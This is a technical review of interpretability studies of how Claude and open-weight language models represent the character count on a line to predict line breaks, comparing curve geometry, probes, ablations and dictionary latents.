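A one-character difference in the count can decide whether a word fits on the line, so the vectors for neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise. Their length also has to stay moderate. How well a curve can meet both requirements depends on how many dimensions it uses.

Suppose that no vector may be longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, 150 evenly spaced counts are 0.013 apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. In six dimensions, a curve can combine waves with one, two and three cycles:

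$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi c}{150},\ \sin\frac{2\pi c}{150},\ \cos\frac{4\pi c}{150},\ \sin\frac{4\pi c}{150},\ \cos\frac{6\pi c}{150},\ \sin\frac{6\pi c}{150}\right)$$

These vectors also have length 1, but neighbouring counts are now about 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as on the circle. The fast waves provide most of this separation. They would not be enough on their own, because the wave with three cycles repeats every 50 counts, so the slow waves are needed to tell those counts apart.

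At the other extreme, a model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This would use many dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues add that it would not be robust to errors in the estimated count. All counts would be equally far apart, so mistaking 42 for 43 would move the activation as far as mistaking it for 142.

Several observations in Claude fit this trade-off. Claude also represents the number of characters remaining on the line with a curve. For values below 40, two principal components capture 92% of the variance, so a shorter range needs fewer dimensions. From layer 0 to layer 3, the probes become more sharply peaked and the outer bands of their similarities grow stronger, as expected from the Fourier argument for a curve that bends more.

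Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing in a simulation that used no eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side along the sequence, a range that matches the error of the probes, and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling curve whose similarities had two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found for colours, dates and years.

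Gurnee and colleagues describe the ringing as optimal with respect to this simple model. In the simulation, ringing appears when neighbouring points must resemble one another, other points must stay apart and dimensions are scarce, but this does not show that training imposes the same conditions on Claude.

They also tested how closely a combination of waves fits the real curve. Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much as that many directions can. They consider this quite close, since waves with fixed periods cannot account for receptive fields widening at larger counts.

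On a Fourier curve, moving from one count to the next rotates each pair of sine and cosine coordinates by a fixed angle, so one linear map shifts the whole curve along itself. This would help a model compare two quantities. Some of Claude's attention heads apply approximately this kind of shift when they match the current count with a slightly larger line width. The curves from the simulation bend just as much, but generally no single linear map shifts them along themselves.

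### Removing and replacing the count

The curve in the averages could be a by-product that later layers don't use, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the count subspace in two ways.

The ablation experiment zeroed the activation's projection onto the top $k$ principal components (the count subspace) at one early layer. The baseline zeroed the projection onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace instead. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a newline.

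The random baseline is weak. A few random directions in a very high-dimensional space contain almost none of the activation, so removing them has little effect. The difference between newlines and other tokens is stronger evidence, because a general disturbance of the activations should also harm other predictions.

The researchers also point out that ablating a subspace removes any unrelated features it carries in superposition. They consider such features less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens, which leaves little room for other features in the same directions.

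The substitution experiment changes the count instead of removing it. It uses the aluminum prompt, whose last line stands at 42 characters. For each alternative count $c$, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for $c$:

$$a_{patched} = a - \mu_{true} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, "also" and "called". To keep the two counts consistent, they set the count on "also" to six less than the count on "called". They ran one version with the full average vectors and another that changed only the six dimensions of the count subspace.

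At a line width of 50, "aluminum" fits only if the count is 41 or less, so substituting a smaller count should make a newline less likely. Changing only the six dimensions shifted Claude's prediction of the line break. The rest of the activation, including whatever it encodes about metals and atomic numbers, was unchanged.

The result is more informative than the ablation because it shows that the location along the curve matters, but it comes from a single prompt. The averages also contain anything that regularly accompanies a count, so substituting a very large count may also add a signal for long lines.

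Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining and got similar results. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found that removing the top count directions in the open model Llama 3.1 8B harms line breaking, while removing random ones does not.

### The curve during training

Principal component analysis returns leading directions for any model, even an untrained one, so it is useful to know when those directions begin to matter. Chaudhari (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, ICML 2026) trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width and tracked the count subspace through training.

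Early in training, ablating the subspace had no effect. Later, the averages for successive counts formed an ordered, one-dimensional curve. The model began predicting line breaks accurately at about the same time, in what Chaudhari calls a phase change. As the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation increased the loss by larger amounts and suppressed line-break predictions.

The absence of an early effect is partly to be expected, because ablation can do little damage to a model that cannot yet predict line breaks. The gradual increase afterwards is more informative because it links the ablation's effect to how far the curve has formed.

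Chaudhari relates the phase change to an escape from a saddle point, a region where the loss is nearly flat but decreases in a few directions. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one of them, as expected when training leaves such a region. Starting from smaller weights slowed the transition.

The task uses a single line width, so the model can learn one fixed threshold for the count, whereas Claude has to infer the width from earlier lines. The study therefore supports the link between the curve and counting, but it cannot show how a model comes to compare the count with a changing limit.

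### Sine waves from any smooth series

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that principal component analysis produces wave-like components from smooth signals even when the signals do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that very different neuroscience datasets can therefore have similar components, so the components alone reveal little about what produced the data.

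An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a short derivation. Suppose that all neurons in a recording follow the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. For small shifts,

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The data now vary in two directions, one for the bell and one for its slope. The slope is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add further terms with more cycles. A similar effect could arise in a language model, with character count in place of time, if many directions in the residual stream had the same response to the count but slightly different peaks.

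Ecologists call a related pattern the horseshoe effect. When they compare sites along a gradient such as altitude, and each site shares species only with its neighbours, the analysis often bends the gradient into an arch.

A random walk is a useful baseline for the character-count curve in Claude. Suppose the average for each count differed from the previous one by an independent random step in a space of very many dimensions. Successive averages would resemble one another, but there would be no other structure. The principal components of such a walk are nevertheless cosine waves that complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which is the horseshoe. The $k$-th component accounts for about $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, so the first six together account for about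 91%.

Claude's 95% is only slightly higher, so a twisting curve that fits into six dimensions is by itself weak evidence of a special representation of the count. The plot also looks like a curve partly because the points are joined in order of count, which comes from the researchers' labels.

The two cases differ in the similarities between their vectors. On the random walk, after the overall mean is subtracted, the first point has an expected similarity of about −0.25 with the middle point, −0.61 with the point three quarters of the way along, and −0.50 with the last point. Once this similarity becomes negative, it stays negative, whereas in Claude it becomes positive again.

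Ringing could also come from projecting a smooth series into too few dimensions, as in the circle example, but six components would then leave out much of the variance. Positive similarity at large distances, together with 95% of the variance in six dimensions, fits neither a random walk nor a projection effect. The table below gives a judgement for each finding.

| Finding in Claude | Could smoothness alone explain it? |
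|---|---|
| Six components hold 95% of the variance | Largely, since a random walk reaches 91% |
| The plotted curve resembles a helix | Possibly, since smooth series often give twisting plots |
| Fourier components explain nearly as much variance as principal components | Largely, since smooth series tend to have wave-like components |
| Similarity becomes positive again at larger distances | No, if six components also hold 95% of the variance |
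| Ten latents rebuild the curve | No, since the dictionary's training did not use character counts |
| Ablation mainly harms newline prediction | No, since the test measures the model's output |
| Substituting another count shifts the line break | No, for the same reason |

Sine waves can also be a real property of the activations and still have a simple origin. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows that the principal components of a physical system are related to Fourier waves whenever its statistics are the same at every location. The circle example assumes the same symmetry, since similarity there depends only on the distance between two points.

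Language has comparable symmetries. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces circles for months and smooth curves for years in word embedding models, and their predictions also match the representations in large language models. The circle for months persists even when they remove every sentence that contains two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, with Fourier waves as the special case for cycles such as the months.

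These theories concern which words occur together. They do not directly predict the curve in Claude, because the model has to compute the character count from token lengths. But line breaking has a similar symmetry, because whether the next word fits depends only on the difference between the line width and the count.

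## Character-count latents in open-weight models

Anthropic has not published Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot check the ten latents or the curve, but they can repeat the analysis on open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) does so for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and examines public dictionaries for three of them.

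The dataset consisted of 1,000 web documents that contained no newlines and were long enough to fill at least ten lines. Each document was wrapped at 150 characters, and every token was labelled with the number of characters since the last newline.

All of these texts have the same line width, whereas the Claude study used 28 widths. With a single width, the character count determines the remaining space on the line, so none of the T-Tech measurements can show whether a latent responds to the count or to the remaining space.

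### Which models predict the line breaks

Some tokenizers merge a newline with neighbouring characters, so Sinii and Balagansky treated any token that contains a newline as a newline token. They measured how often a model's top prediction was such a token at the places where a line really ended:

| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% |
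| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1% |

Size alone does not explain these differences. GPT-2 XL has over three times as many parameters as Pythia-410M, yet it predicts fewer than a third as many line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the cause is the training data, particularly how much fixed-width text it contains. This is plausible, but the two families also encode token position differently. GPT-2's table of position vectors evidently helps little here, because the number of tokens since the last newline gives only a rough estimate of the character count.

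The accuracy score covers only the places where a line ended, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%. To penalise early breaks as well, Todd and colleagues measured how far the first newline that Llama 3.1 8B predicted on each line was from the correct place. The average error was 13.5 characters, for line widths of up to 300 characters. It was larger for wide lines and for texts with few earlier lines to learn from. About a third of the breaks came too early.

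### Best layers and probe accuracy

Sinii and Balagansky then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the residual stream. At the layer where the probe did best, they averaged the activations for each count and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
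| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the open models, the best layer is never one of the first two, whereas a probe on Claude reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. The probes on the open models are also much less accurate. If all counts up to 150 are about equally common, an R² of 0.791 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters and 0.363 to about 35, compared with 43 for always guessing the middle of the line.

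Small differences in the table should carry little weight. Todd and colleagues also found that layer 5 is the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but their probe reached an R² of 0.86 there. They used counts from 20 to 150, while Sinii and Balagansky used the whole line, which may explain the gap. The two studies agree closely on the shape of the representation. Todd and colleagues found 96.8% of the variance in three components, two of which rotate with the count while the third rises almost steadily.

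The probe results track the newline results poorly. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160M than from Pythia-410M, yet the smaller model predicts only a little over half as many line breaks. Gemma 3 4B has one of the weakest probes but belongs to a family that predicts most line breaks. A model may represent the count without being able to compare it with the line width, which would explain the Pythia-160M result. A model may also store the count in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, which could be the case in Gemma 3.

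In the six stronger models, three components explain more of the variance than the roughly 83% they would explain for a random walk. GPT-2 falls slightly below that level, so its averages change less smoothly than a random walk. Averaging also makes the curve look tidier than the individual activations are. An ideal helix that Todd and colleagues fitted to individual tokens in Llama captured 69% of the variance in the three dimensions they examined.

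### A period close to the line width

In the plane of the first two principal components, each count $c$ has an angle $\theta_c$ around the centre. Sinii and Balagansky fitted a straight line to these angles and converted its slope into a period:

$$\theta_c \approx \omega c + b, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi}{|\omega|}$$

The period was 154.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 for Qwen3 8B, 155.1 for Gemma 2 9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. The paper gives the unit as tokens, but the angles are indexed by character count, so the periods are in characters. It also reports that a period of about 155 matches the length of the wrapped lines.

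That match is probably a product of the analysis, because the principal components of a smooth series tend to be waves that fit its range. The same fit to the random walk over 150 counts gives a period of about 184 characters and an R² of 0.98, although a random walk is not periodic. The fits for the language models have an R² between 0.89 and 0.98, so these high values are not evidence of a real cycle.

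GPT-2's period is close to that of a random walk. The curves of the three stronger models turn further, nearly a full circle per line, so their shape differs from a random walk's. Wrapping the same documents at 100 characters would test whether the period is fixed or depends on the range of character counts. A fixed period would stay near 155, while one that depends on the range would shrink to roughly 100.

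Sinii and Balagansky also found that the curve turns anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and concluded that the direction depends on the model. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one of the two axes reverses the curve's direction, so the direction carries no information.

### Latents ranked by variance

For the dictionary analysis, Sinii and Balagansky used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had released: Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gao and colleagues. They took the autoencoder for each model's best layer, computed the tuning curve of every latent and ranked the latents by the variance of that curve:

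$$V_i = \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\bar z_i(c)\big)$$

Here $\bar z_i(c)$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ at count $c$. They chose variance because, unlike a rank correlation, it also finds latents that are active only over a limited range of counts.

Some of the highest-ranked latents have a single activation peak. The fourth-ranked latent in Llama peaks near a count of 62, and the fifth-ranked one in Gemma 2 peaks near 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents are spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that many position-tuned latents encode the count together, rather than one latent whose activation rises with the count.

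The bumps support this conclusion better than the spread of the peaks does, because any 20 irregular curves would have peaks in many places. GPT-2 shows the same spread, although it barely tracks the count and its tuning curves are less clean and are biased towards the ends of the line. To show tiling, latents must also have limited receptive fields that overlap in order, as the ten latents in Claude do.

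Ranking by variance also favours latents with large activations. Doubling the height of a latent's tuning curve quadruples its score. A set of weakly active latents that evenly tile the character count could rank below a few strong latents that vary with the count for other reasons. The Claude search also required smooth tuning curves.

Short training passages may also limit the GPT-2 dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders on passages of 64 tokens, only about two lines of the T-Tech texts. Chughtai and Lau found that latents at the input of GPT-2 misfire beyond the length of their training passages. A similar failure at layer 6 would distort the tuning curves, so GPT-2's irregular latents could come from the dictionary as well as from the model.

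Sinii and Balagansky compared the tuning curves with Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which a language model writes from examples that activate each latent. The labels often sounded plausible but missed that the latent tracked the character count. Searching a public dictionary for terms such as "line position" would therefore miss many of these latents. A labelling model that reads passages without counting characters has the same difficulty as the human readers of Claude's latents.

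### Projection and reconstruction

Sinii and Balagansky also tested whether the selected latents preserve the curve. They projected the average activation for each count onto the span of these latents, which is the set of all weighted sums of their decoder vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the projected curve nearly matches the original along the first five principal components. The match is weaker along the sixth component in Llama, and the gaps are larger in GPT-2.

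Gurnee and colleagues ran a stricter test on Claude, in which they rebuilt the activations from the latents' own activations. The two procedures differ in where the weights come from. For a set $S$ of selected latents with decoder vectors $d_i$, they give

$$\text{projection: } \sum_{i \in S} a_i(c)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \sum_{i \in S} \bar z_i(c)\, d_i$$

In the projection, the weights $a_i(c)$ are the numbers that bring the sum closest to the true average, computed without the encoder. They may be negative, and all of them may be nonzero at every count. In the reconstruction, the weights are the values of the tuning curves.

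If we keep only the latents at 0° and 36° in the ten-latent circle, their two decoder vectors still span the whole plane. Projecting onto them therefore reproduces the entire circle exactly, even though the other eight latents are missing. The reconstruction from their activations, however, covers only the arc from about −26° to 62° and is zero everywhere else.

The same applies to a curve that lies mostly in three dimensions, as Llama's does. Three latents with suitable decoder vectors could pass the test even if they were ramps. They could also pass if they responded to something unrelated that shares those directions, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues also raise about their ablation.

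The T-Tech test is still informative because 20 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would capture only about 0.5% of a vector's squared length on average. The agreement therefore shows that the selected latents' decoder vectors point along the curve's own directions, but not that their activations trace the curve. Researchers could check whether they do without running the model again, because the tuning curves already supply the weights for the reconstruction.

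### Neurons with the same tuning curves

In Gemma 3 4B, some of the tiles turn out to belong to the language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoder latents with the neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. A neuron in these MLPs takes two dot products with the input $x$ and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth version of ReLU:

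$$a_i = \sigma(w_i^{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_i^{up} \cdot x)$$

The neuron responds approximately to the direction $w_i^{up} + w_i^{gate}$ when its activation is large and positive, and to $w_i^{up} - w_i^{gate}$ when it is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with an input direction and an output direction, just as a latent has an encoder and a decoder vector. They call a latent a neuron feature, in effect a copy of a neuron, if both of its vectors have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

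Copies are common in later layers. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9% of the 262,000 latents in a public Gemma Scope transcoder but account for 64% of all latent activations.

To find character-count latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at eleven widths from 30 to 80 characters and computed tuning curves for latents and neurons. They kept curves that met three conditions:

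- The peak lies between 10 and 70 characters.
- The peak stands out from the rest of the curve by a set amount.
- The bump is between 8 and 35 characters wide at half its height.

Seven of the eight cleanest latents at layer 20 each follow the tuning curve of a single neuron, with a similar peak and width. Most of the seven also match their neuron's weights, but one resembles its neuron only in the shape of the curve.

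Weights are a more reliable sign of a copy than tuning curves. The eighth latent has a broad tuning curve that correlates above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, yet none of those neurons matches its encoder. Among so many neurons, some will resemble almost any smooth curve by chance. The rank correlations for the seven matched latents range from 0.44 to 0.98, so the weakest match would not be convincing without the weights.

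The proportion of neuron copies also falls sharply beyond this selection, to 27 (19%) of the 142 latents that pass the filter across all 34 layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the filter too loose because it admits latents whose single bump is not sharp. Their claim that line-position latents are mostly neuron copies therefore holds for the clean examples at layer 20, but a peaked tuning curve alone does not imply a matching neuron, since the other 115 latents lack one.

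### The late spiral in Gemma 3 4B

The neuron copies begin at layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski link this to a change in the shape of the count representation. In their plots of the first three principal components, the averages nearly form a line in the early layers, with the larger counts crowded at one end. A smooth spiral appears at layers 18 to 22, far later than in Claude.

It is not entirely clear whether these plots show the average residual stream, as the text and the plot's title indicate, or average neuron activations with all but the strongest neurons set to zero, as the caption describes. Only averages of the residual stream would show that the count representation itself becomes a spiral late in the model. Averages of neuron activations would instead show that the neurons in those layers respond to the count in a regular way.

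The text and caption also differ on layer 26. According to the text, the curve gains extra grooves there, which may be waves with more cycles, but according to the caption, it dissipates.

The T-Tech results are consistent with the residual-stream interpretation. For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe on the residual stream was most accurate at layer 18, where the averages lay almost entirely in three dimensions. If the larger counts are crowded together in the early layers, a linear probe would also be inaccurate there. The two studies used different texts and widths, so this agreement is suggestive but does not establish what the plots show.

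The character count affects the output most in different layers from those with the clearest spiral. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, while ablating peaked neurons in the later layers reduces newline accuracy only slightly. One explanation is that the early layers already pass the count to the components that compare it with the line width, which in Claude are attention heads. Much of the decision may be complete by layer 18, in which case the late tiles would describe the model's activations correctly but contribute little to its line breaks.

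### Does dictionary training create the tiles?

The sparsity penalty alone can make a dictionary divide the line into ranges, but at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B the model evidently makes this division itself, at least in part, because the matching neurons existed before the transcoder was trained. The neurons that respond to token position in OPT and GPT-2 are likewise part of the models themselves.

This finding depends on the type of dictionary. A transcoder predicts the MLP output, which is the sum of the individual neurons' contributions, so a latent can efficiently reproduce part of that sum by copying a neuron that responds to, say, counts around 40. The residual stream has no such built-in components for an autoencoder to copy. The T-Tech latents come from residual-stream autoencoders, and Claude's latents come from a crosscoder that reads the residual stream in early layers, where attention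 heads build most of the curve. Neuron copying may therefore not explain either set of latents.

The researchers kept only the 32 most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, which may also have sharpened the neurons' tuning curves. A neuron that responds weakly to a wide range of counts would then appear active only near its peak, where it ranks among the strongest. This imposed sparsity has a similar effect to the sparsity in a dictionary. The neurons are real parts of the model, but their narrow receptive fields may be partly a result of the cut-off.

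Gurnee and colleagues attribute the stability of Claude's ten latents to the fixed start of the line. Different dictionaries could also find the same tiles if the tiles were copies of neurons, since the neurons do not change between transcoder training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of 256,000 latents for layer 22 from different random starting points. About 20,000 latents recurred in both, and 12,600 of these were neuron copies. The proportion depends on the training method. In transcoders with the activation function that Gemma Scope uses, about 67,000 latents recurred, far more than the 13,000 neuron copies. Neither comparison was specific to character-count latents.

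A dictionary can divide one neuron's tile among several latents. At layer 21, two latents match the same neuron, and their tuning curves are slightly offset from each other. At layer 20, one latent matches the positive side of a neuron and another matches its negative side, while a third follows the neuron's positive tuning curve without closely matching its weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such groups of latents may explain the ringing in Claude. Duplicated latents cannot be the whole explanation, because the averaged activations in Claude also show ringing and were not produced by a dictionary. Their other suggestion fits the evidence better: latents that differ between training runs may be tiling some underlying curve, and a neuron may lie on the same curve. Both the neurons and the latents would then reflect one continuous representation. They leave this for future work.

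### Other variables and public graphs

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* extends the question to four other ordered variables: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. The study covers Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Variables that the model can compute from the token itself had curved representations with tiles like place cells. Variables that require information from several tokens, or an understanding of meaning, had representations with more dimensions or no coherent shape.

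Character count does not fit this division. A model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to compute it, yet the count traces a clear curve in Claude and in several open models. The amount of relevant training data may also matter, since text with fixed line widths is common. The same study found that, for indentation, attention heads that rotate one curve to align it with another did so 4 to 10 times more strongly in Qwen3 4B than in the Gemma models.

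Gurnee and colleagues have shared attribution graphs of line breaking in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, which are built from transcoders and public on Neuronpedia. Each graph traces one prompt with a fixed line width. Readers can use the graphs to find latents that respond to the character count or the line width and follow their influence on the predicted newline. But a single prompt shows only which latents are active at one count. Measuring their receptive fields requires tuning curves over many texts, and checking for neuron copies requires the weights of the model and the transcoder.

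## Comparing the latents with the curve

Researchers can trace the same computation from latent to latent, with an attribution graph, or from curve to curve. Gurnee and colleagues did both for the step in which Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line, so we can compare the two descriptions on the same task.

### The end of the line in latents

In the graph for the aluminum prompt, latents for line width are active on the newline token, and latents for character count are active on "called". An attention head compares the two tokens through its key and query vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the head's attention score back to latents, the leading latent on the newline represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the leading latent on the current token represented a count of 35 to 50.

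Let $z_i$ and $d_i$ be the activations and decoder vectors of the count latents on the current token, and $z'_j$ and $d'_j$ those of the width latents on the newline. With the head's query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$, the score is approximately

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = (W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d'_j)$$

Each weight $M_{ij}$ links one count latent to one width latent.

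About a third of the way through the model, the head's output activates a family of latents that respond to the number of characters remaining on the line, regardless of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

Latents later in the model combine the remaining space with the next word. Break predictors are active only if the most likely next token is too long for the line. The most influential latent in the aluminum graph is a break predictor. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum", and its two largest inputs are latents for the word "aluminum" and for the approaching end of the line. Break suppressors do the opposite when the next token just fits.

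Some latents in both families also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This helps when the model is wrong about the next word, because the actual word must still be short enough to fit.

The labels make each stage easy to follow, but they are coarse. A line width of 40 to 60 and a count of 35 to 50 could mean anything from 25 characters remaining to 10 characters too many. The precise information is in how strongly the latents are active and in the weights between all the pairs.

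### The same comparison as a rotation

Line width has its own curve on newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, one per value, as they had for character count. They then passed the count probes through the query matrix of the head in the graph, which they call a boundary head, and the width probes through its key matrix.

Gurnee and colleagues report that, in the residual stream, the probe for a count of $i$ is most similar to the probe for a line width of $i$, but the cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the boundary head's matrices are applied, the highest similarity is close to 1, and a count of $i$ aligns with a slightly larger width, $i + \epsilon$. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. Because of the shift, the boundary head attends to the newline when the count is slightly below the width, and the same weights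 work for any line width.

A circle shows how a single matrix can do this. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2.4°, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and that the head rotates the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters. For a count $i$ and a line width $k$, the score is

$$\cos\big(2.4°\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

The score is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. Extra dimensions make the peak sharper. When the remaining space differs from $\epsilon$ by 20 characters, the score is 0.67 on the circle but −0.08 on the six-dimensional curve of waves with one, two and three cycles. The ringing in the curves also appears in the scores, but the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, suppresses the weaker matches it causes.

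Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would not let the head detect how close a line is to its end. If the model stored the character count and the line width as single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 120 at width 150 would then score 18,000 and a count of 48 at width 50 only 2,400, although the second line is much closer to its end. This argument has a gap, because a head that could also read a constant from both tokens could compute the difference $i - k$. A stronger reason for a curve is that the vectors must have moderate length and still separate neighbouring counts.

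The ten-latent circle shows what the rotation looks like in latents. If ten latents cover the count and ten cover the width, their peaks are 15 characters apart and the head has 100 weights. For a head that looks for five remaining characters, the rotation is 12°. The count latent that peaks at 45 then has these weights:

| Peak of the width latent | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

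The strongest weight links the latents for equal count and width, which would suggest that the head detects a line with no space left. The five-character offset appears only as an asymmetry between the neighbouring weights, 0.91 on one side and 0.67 on the other. The curve shows this offset directly, but recovering it from the latents requires the whole table.

### Three heads and a separating plane

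A single boundary head gives an ambiguous answer. The output of one head in Claude is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, because its response rises and then falls again. Claude has about three boundary heads in each of several sets, and each head in a set uses a different offset. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the outputs vary most over these ranges:

| Head | Characters remaining |
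|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions on which the values are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that others had to supply the curvature, and then found them. This supports the geometric description, since a list of latents would not have given them the same reason to look. The heads also cover the range of remaining distances with overlapping responses, and they are parts of the model rather than of a dictionary.

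The final step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for each number of remaining characters from 1 to 15, and for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. Adding one average from each set gives a point for every combination of remaining space and word length. In three principal components, a plane separates the words that fit from those that do not.

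In the aluminum prompt, 8 characters remain and " aluminum" needs 9, including its space, so the point falls on the newline side. The point for " tin", which needs 4, falls on the other side. If both quantities increased along the same direction, 8 remaining characters and a 9-character word would give the same sum as 12 remaining characters and a 5-character word, although only the second word fits.

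On real text, the plane had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that, given one token followed by a newline and one that is not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. The errors come from the three-dimensional approximation and from Claude's incorrect predictions of the next word.

The latents and the geometry give the most similar descriptions of how Claude predicts a line break. A latent's encoder defines a flat boundary in activation space, so a latent that predicts breaks detects activations on one side of a plane. The geometry explains why a flat boundary is enough, while the latents show which word Claude expects and how the probabilities of other tokens change.

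### What both descriptions leave out

Gurnee and colleagues found no simple geometric account for the parts of the computation that involve meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum", and relied on latents for those parts. They also did not explain how Claude handles words of several tokens. Claude's predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions on the same text without newlines, so it does not seem to simply take the probability of every word that is too long and add it to the newline's.

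Another gap appears with unusual text, such as the string "@@", which marks sections in listings of code changes. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, the newline prediction broke down. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, disrupted it substantially. The effect tended to be larger for strings that drew more attention from the counting heads.

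The researchers found this by checking what the heads do on other kinds of text. The tuning curves and averaged activations would not have predicted it, since both come from wrapped prose.

### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues describe latents and curves as dual views of one object. The activations of the ten count latents fully describe the character count, apart from reconstruction error, and so does a position on the curve. Similarly, the boundary head's matrices can be described either by a table of weights between latents or as a rotation of the curve.

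They consider the curve a simpler description than the latents. In their terms, latents impose a "complexity tax" by breaking the computation into many pieces and hiding the structure that connects them. In the circle example, three boundary heads would need 300 weights between latents but only three offsets between curves. The actual saving is smaller because the geometric account also has to specify the curves, but the saving grows with the number of operations on the same curve.

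Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless doubt that they would have understood the computation without latents, since their attempts with probes and activation swaps alone had failed. They regard the latents as a true description that dictionary learning can find automatically. The geometric description takes researchers a lot of time and is easiest to construct for continuous variables they already know about.

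Chughtai and Lau are more sceptical of labels. They object that 50 accurate labels for position latents omit how the decoder vectors lie relative to one another. This objection also applies to the boundary head, because the offset depends on that arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues would agree that something is missing, but they treat the missing structure as a problem that further analysis can reduce.

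Bhalla and colleagues go further and propose that geometric objects, rather than single directions, should be the basic units of interpretation. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The open question is whether the latents organise that geometry in a useful way.

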